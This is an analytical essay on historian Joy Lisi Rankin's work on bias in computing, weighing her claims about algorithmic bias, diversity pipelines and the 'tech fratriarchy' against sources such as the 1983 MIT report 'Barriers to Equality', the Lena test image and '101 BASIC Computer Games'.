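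A more basic objection to Rankin's conclusion is that history alone can't show which system is biased, how badly, or how to correct it. Amazon learned of the problem from the ratings. West and colleagues describe a study in which Facebook showed job ads to different groups even though the advertisers had chosen the same audience and hadn't intended the difference. Ads for lumber jobs went disproportionately to white men, and ads for supermarket cashiers to women. Anyone familiar with the history of work might have guessed that pattern, but it took an experiment to show that Facebook's delivery system was producing it.

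The same is true of face analysis, which Rankin said works far worse for Black people and women when it monitors online exams. In *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study that West and colleagues discuss, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified faces by gender. The systems made the most errors on darker-skinned women and the fewest on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru had good historical reasons to look for a gap, but to measure it they had to assemble a new set of photographs with a better balance of gender and skin color.

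Measurement has limits too. Uber's face check locked some transgender drivers out of their accounts. A test would reveal the errors, and an engineer might then want more photographs of people in transition. Researchers elsewhere had already collected transgender people's YouTube videos for such a purpose without their consent. West and colleagues suggest that it may be better to let drivers prove their identity some other way. That solution comes from thinking about what the drivers need, and neither an error rate nor a history of computing would show that.

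A narrower version of Rankin's conclusion therefore holds. People who build systems that judge other people should know how their data came about, and historians can help with that early on, when a company can still choose different data or drop the idea. Historians can't replace the testing and independent auditing that West and colleagues also call for.

### Recruiting more women and minorities

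Rankin criticizes most corporate diversity efforts for focusing on the "pipeline", the route from school to a technical job. In her view, companies that do this assume the problem arises before people join them and don't question their own practices. They also ignore the women and Black people who have been doing technical work all along.

Good evidence supports her view. In 2016 Facebook's chief diversity officer wrote that better representation would depend on more people gaining skills through public education. Yet according to figures that West and colleagues cite, 91 large Silicon Valley companies hired higher percentages of Black, Latino and multiracial employees than Facebook that year, while drawing on much the same schools. West and colleagues also report that almost half of the women who go into technology eventually leave, more than double the rate for men. At that rate, training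 two women adds only about one to the long-term workforce.

Still, the supply of graduates limits how many women the industry can hire. Going by the NCES figures, women earned about 22% of American computing doctorates, the usual training for a research job, in 2017–18. Women made up only 10% of AI researchers at Google and 15% at Facebook, so supply probably doesn't explain the whole gap at either company. One company can exceed 22% by recruiting harder, but that leaves fewer women for its rivals to hire. Only training more women would raise the industry's total.

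Pipeline research also overlaps with Rankin's concerns more than her criticism suggests. Many of the studies that West and colleagues reviewed found that stereotypes and open hostility drive women and minorities away from computing, often while they are still in school. West and colleagues are just as critical of relying on the pipeline, but they still recommend recruiting beyond elite universities, along with publishing pay by race and gender and tying executives' incentives to hiring and retention. Training and workplace reform depend on each other, because training supplies new recruits and reform gives them a reason to stay.

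### Technology and jobs

Rankin has a similar interest in who does the work in automation. Lina Moe, the Columbia curator who interviewed her for Overdue Conversations, raised the fear that technology will destroy jobs and the answer economists often give, that it creates as many as it destroys. Rankin rejected both, saying that technology changes how people work, often brings a new kind of labor and affects how much each kind is worth.

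Her example was the word "computer", which used to mean a person who did calculations, often a woman. As electronic computing became more important, men got most of the prestigious and well-paid jobs, while employers treated women's work as less skilled. She recalled a 1980s *New York Times* article that compared women in computing to the mill workers of nineteenth-century Lowell, Massachusetts, whose skilled labor had earned them little pay or respect.

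Rankin and the economists are mostly answering different questions. The economists' reply is about the total number of jobs, which could stay the same while the better ones passed from women to men. Her account of who gained and who lost usefully adds to it. But her own example shows that she can't be literally right that technology never destroys jobs. Nobody now makes a living as a human computer, and a woman who lost that job in the 1950s was no better off when a man found work as a programmer.

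## How does Rankin explain hostility to women in computing, and what has she done since?

In her book, Rankin described men harassing women on PLATO. She proposed a wider explanation in a short 2022 article, "Misogyny and the Making of the Tech Fratriarchy." It appeared in *New Histories of Computational Personhood*, a group of essays edited by Cohen and Richmond (2022) for the film and media journal *JCMS*. She starts from the claim that other historians have traced how computing became masculine, but nobody has analyzed how it became misogynist. She considers that second history crucial to understanding why the technology industry is hostile to women, including trans women.

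### The MIT report of 1983

Rankin's main source is *Barriers to Equality in Academia* (1983), a report by women in MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science and its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Nineteen graduate students and research staff compiled the list of incidents it is based on and asked readers to cite them as a group. Every woman who was a computer science graduate student in residence at MIT in 1981 took part, which makes the report much stronger than a collection of complaints from a self-selected group.

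Rankin writes that *Barriers to Equality* took seven years by its authors' reckoning, but the report's timeline gives a shorter history. Efforts to address women's problems in the department went back to at least 1976, but the authors began meeting weekly only in the fall of 1981. They gave their list to the faculty the following April and finished the report in February 1983. Rankin also quotes a line about "prevailing attitudes" as if it described the report, when it describes a 1981 paper by Candace Sidner, the third woman to earn an MIT doctorate in computer science. Neither mistake weakens her argument much.

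The incidents range from irritating to criminal. A male graduate student would physically push one woman away from a single-user machine when he wanted a turn. Another student kept inviting a woman to dinner after she had turned him down at least twice a week for two months. A colleague put his hand on a woman's breast while they were talking in her office. One computer system held a picture of a nude woman, which people printed and sometimes used to show off the graphics.

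Women who tried to adapt got contradictory advice. One heard that she was too feminine and not pushy enough to get through MIT, while others heard that they were "so aggressive." Some stopped talking to male professors and students, or avoided the informal technical conversations where graduate students learn much of their trade. According to the authors, some very capable women left without finishing their degrees.

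Still, the authors wrote mostly about what they called subtle discrimination, much of which they thought was unintended. In their introduction, the MIT women thanked the administration and faculty for their support and compared the behavior in only "a few research groups" to that of a locker room. A preface to an online copy at the University of Washington praises the report for addressing the many small ways well-meaning people hold women back, rather than flagrant harassment. Rankin's reading is much harsher, and it depends on what she means by misogyny.

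### Misogyny as enforcement

Rankin uses the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny. Manne's book *Down Girl* (2018) defines misogyny from the point of view of the women it affects. On this account, misogyny enforces two kinds of rule: women must give men certain things, such as care, attention and sex, and they must not take others, such as money, status and public recognition, away from dominant men. A man can enforce these rules without feeling the hatred of women that "misogyny" means in everyday speech.

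Rankin sorts the MIT incidents into what the women had to give and what they could not count on receiving. The first group includes agreeing to dates, giving out their telephone numbers, giving up their computing time and putting up with neck rubs. The second includes a supervisor, financial support, credit for their expertise and a place in technical discussions.

This charge differs from calling a field male-dominated or masculine. MIT's computer science program was male-dominated, with women making up only 13 of its 149 graduate students in the fall of 1981. It was masculine in that people there took an aggressive style of argument as a sign of competence. The authors pointed out that a quiet man could suffer from that too. But the woman who kept losing her place at the machine noted that this didn't happen to the men in her group, which makes the incident evidence of misogyny in Manne's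 sense. Rankin also avoids the phrase "toxic masculinity" because people usually apply it to individuals and she is describing a system.

Manne's definition suits the report, even though "misogyny" is a strong word, because the MIT women who wrote it also cared more about what men did than about what men felt. In their recommendations, they asked for a change in outward behavior first, since they couldn't expect attitudes to change immediately. Rankin can therefore call an act misogynist even if the man meant no harm.

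Rankin sometimes makes the rules sound firmer than the evidence allows. She writes that women were obligated to wear two-piece bathing suits to summer technical meetings. In *Barriers to Equality*, a secretary told one woman that the host of a meeting would prefer that she wear one for swimming. The request was offensive, but it was one host's reported wish. In Rankin's favor, *Barriers to Equality* uses examples chosen as representative, with some details altered to protect the people involved.

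A harder problem is that "enforcement" implies the behavior served to keep women in their place. The authors, more simply, attributed much of the unwanted attention to there being so few women. One dinner invitation is no great burden, but a woman in a department that was 90% male might get a great many. They expected that having more women would relieve many of the problems. Manne, according to Rankin, thinks that women's success often provokes more hostility. Someone could test these expectations by following several laboratories as their share of women rose. MIT's figures show women's share of computer science graduate students rising from 6.0% in 1973 to 12.1% in 1982, but they don't measure hostility over those years. The authors did report that harassment increased in a few cases after they circulated their list, although most of the men's reactions were positive.

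### Why "fratriarchy"?

Rankin found the word "fratriarchy" in Amanda Montell's *Wordslut*, which defines it as a social structure whose power comes from a brotherhood. She liked that it echoes college fraternities because she thinks sexist technology culture took shape in university computer centers, and later in dormitories and on company campuses. Her definition of the tech fratriarchy adds misogyny to the brotherhood.

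The word fits some of the MIT incidents well, in which men with no formal authority over a woman settled her position among themselves. After a ski trip, the men explicitly discussed which of them would be the one woman's "partner" for the night. A student who had often had lunch with a fellow teaching assistant complained to a friend that another man was "muscling in on my territory."

But the men at MIT didn't all act as one brotherhood. Eight of them, from a discussion group that met regularly because of the women's list, wrote an appendix to the report urging men to object to a colleague's inappropriate behavior even if this offended their friends. An account of the tech fratriarchy also needs to explain men like these, whom Rankin's article doesn't mention.

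### Pin-ups, test images and games

Rankin then traces one element of the MIT report, the nude picture on the computer, back through the history of computing. Her earliest example comes from SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), the air defense system that IBM, MIT and the US military built in the 1950s. Its screens were for monitoring radar, but by the end of the decade they could also display a nearly naked woman copied from an *Esquire* calendar. In 1960 Lawrence Roberts, later known as a "father of the internet", used a *Playboy* model as the sample image in his MIT master's thesis.

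The best-known case is the Lena image. In early 1973, Alexander Sawchuk and his team at the University of Southern California scanned part of a 1972 *Playboy* centerfold of the Swedish model Lena Forsén, according to Digital Camera World's *The patron saint of JPEG has been cancelled* (2024). Engineers used the scan as a standard test picture for about 50 years. Rankin was struck that someone in the laboratory had the magazine on hand.

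On April 1, 2024, two years after Rankin's article, the IEEE (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers), a major publisher of computing research, stopped accepting new manuscripts containing the "Lena" image. 404 Media's *Scientific Journal Bans Images of ‘Lena,’ Researchers’ Favorite Centerfold* quotes the IEEE's notice to engineers.

She found two more examples in *101 BASIC Computer Games*, which Digital Equipment Corporation first published in 1973. Its author, David Ahl, claimed it was the first computer book to sell a million copies. One program, BUNNY, printed the *Playboy* rabbit. Another, UGLY, drew what the book called "an ugly woman" from three numbers the user typed in. The program listing labels these only A, B and C, but the sample runs show that they are her breast, waist and hip measurements. The book's illustration shows a fat woman looking alarmed as a belt machine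 shakes her body.

Rankin notes that none of the other 99 programs refers directly to men or women. She is right that this makes BUNNY and UGLY stand out, since the book brought up either sex only to put women's bodies on display. It also means that a girl could have typed in most of the book without coming across anything like those two programs.

Rankin argues that such images enforced a norm in which women gave their bodies while men took the power and wealth. UGLY is her strongest evidence, because the program mocks a woman for failing to meet a standard. The Lena image is a harder case, because an engineer who used it in the 1990s may have wanted only to compare a result with earlier papers. His motive isn't decisive under Manne's definition, so Rankin needs evidence of how the picture affected women who had to work with it. The MIT authors gave such evidence about their own laboratories,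 where they said obscene material made it harder for women to establish themselves as professionals. Rankin has no comparable testimony about Lena or the BASIC games.

### From one university to an industry

These examples come from the military, two universities and a popular book, so the problem wasn't confined to one laboratory. But Rankin picked them because they show women as sexual objects, so they can't show how common such images were. They also can't show that computing *became* misogynist. The SAGE pin-up dates from a decade when, as she said on Overdue Conversations, many women worked in computing, and she doesn't describe an earlier, friendlier culture to compare it with.

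The MIT report has some evidence on whether computing was worse than other fields. Peter Elias, the department's associate head for computer science, told colleagues in 1982 that more complaints of this kind came from computer science than from the rest of electrical engineering. He thought the area's "distinctive geography and workstyle" might be partly responsible. The department's other large areas were also overwhelmingly male, with women making up 9.3% to 16.4% of their graduate students, so the number of women alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But the computer scientists had just spent months compiling their complaints, so some of the gap may reflect how well they had organized.

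Other parts of the report suggest that these problems were not peculiar to computing. The authors said that most of the problems were not specific to their area and that many of them had met similar ones at other institutions. Mary Rowe, a special assistant to MIT's president, wrote in an appendix that pornography on walls and sexist jokes were so common that many people no longer consciously noticed them. Robert Birgeneau, the dean of MIT's School of Science, wrote in his introduction to a later report on the school's women faculty that the effects of discrimination there were real, though he believed the discrimination was usually unconscious.

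A proper comparison would require asking women in computing, chemistry, medicine and law about the same kinds of incidents over the same years. If their answers were similar, the cause would lie in American workplaces generally, and the tech fratriarchy would be one example of a wider problem. If computing came out worse than fields with a similar share of women, Rankin would have good reason to look for a cause in computing itself. One possible cause, already in her article, is that shared computers made pin-ups easy to copy and hard to get rid of. In his 1974 book *Computer Lib*, Ted Nelson described office-mates rushing to print a nude made of typed characters from a public file on a time-sharing system. The cleverest of them had it punched onto cards so that he could load it again.

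Rankin cites Emily Chang's *Brotopia* and Anna Wiener's memoir *Uncanny Valley* to connect the laboratories of 1983 with today's companies. These books can show that harassment persists in Silicon Valley, but not how often it happens. West and colleagues reported that women leave technology jobs at a high rate. This is more direct evidence about the whole industry, but it doesn't show why each woman left.

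### What other historians say

Mar Hicks attributes Britain's loss of women programmers mainly to employment policy. According to the Computer History Museum's *Women, Gender, Sexuality, and Computing History*, Hicks argues that employers presumed women would marry and kept them under a glass ceiling, which left the country short of skilled computing workers. According to a review in De Programmatica Ipsum, Janet Abbate emphasizes in *Recoding Gender* what people assumed each sex could do. Nathan Ensmenger, whom Rankin cites, sees university computer centers as key to forming a masculine culture.

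Rankin is right that these are mostly accounts of who got the work and what kind of person seemed suited to it, while hers is about how people treated the women already there. But the difference is smaller than she suggests. Hicks had already described misogyny in Manne's sense, because a government that stops trained women from advancing and gives the good jobs to men is enforcing a rule about what women may take. Abbate's explanation also accounts for much of the MIT report, which has a subsection on men's doubts about women's qualifications. One faculty member told a woman that women made poor engineers because little girls play with dolls while boys build things.

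Hicks often hears another explanation, that women just didn't like computing as much as men did. The MIT report is good evidence that this can't be the full explanation. The women who wrote it had chosen computer science and won places at one of the hardest programs to enter, and they complained that other people kept interrupting their work.

Rankin concludes that recognizing the industry as misogynist is a necessary step toward justice. Recognizing the harm is probably necessary, but calling it misogyny may not be. The MIT authors wrote of subtle discrimination, and Elias still saw a significant increase in sensitivity among students, faculty and staff. Even that milder language angered many men, and a harsher term might have driven away some of the allies the authors gained.

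Her advice to start from sources written by the people who suffered is more useful to historians, though even a document by women about sexism can leave out the women with the least status. When the MIT women first circulated their list, secretaries in the laboratories objected that several items demeaned them. The women who had written the list admitted they had been insensitive and removed those items.

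### Rankin's work since the article

Rankin had already written about the tech fratriarchy in "The Motherboard: On the Erasure of Computing's Diverse Past", a four-page essay in the summer 2021 issue of the art magazine *Spike*. Her 2022 article refers readers to it for more on the term. The contributor note to the 2022 article describes her as leading research at AI Now, so she left no earlier than about 2022. The note also mentions that she was writing a second book.

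In April 2024 Rankin recorded a conversation for the podcast Computing Up, which the hosts released on April 27, 2025. According to the episode page, *Computing Then And Now with Joy Lisi Rankin* (2025), she and the hosts discussed the history of computing and its systemic biases from the 1960s to "the techbros of today". The page describes her as an author, historian and academic but names no employer.

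Web and news searches found no current post for Rankin, no published second book and no new writing from 2025 or 2026. She may well be working somewhere that doesn't advertise it, and a historian's second book can take more than four years.
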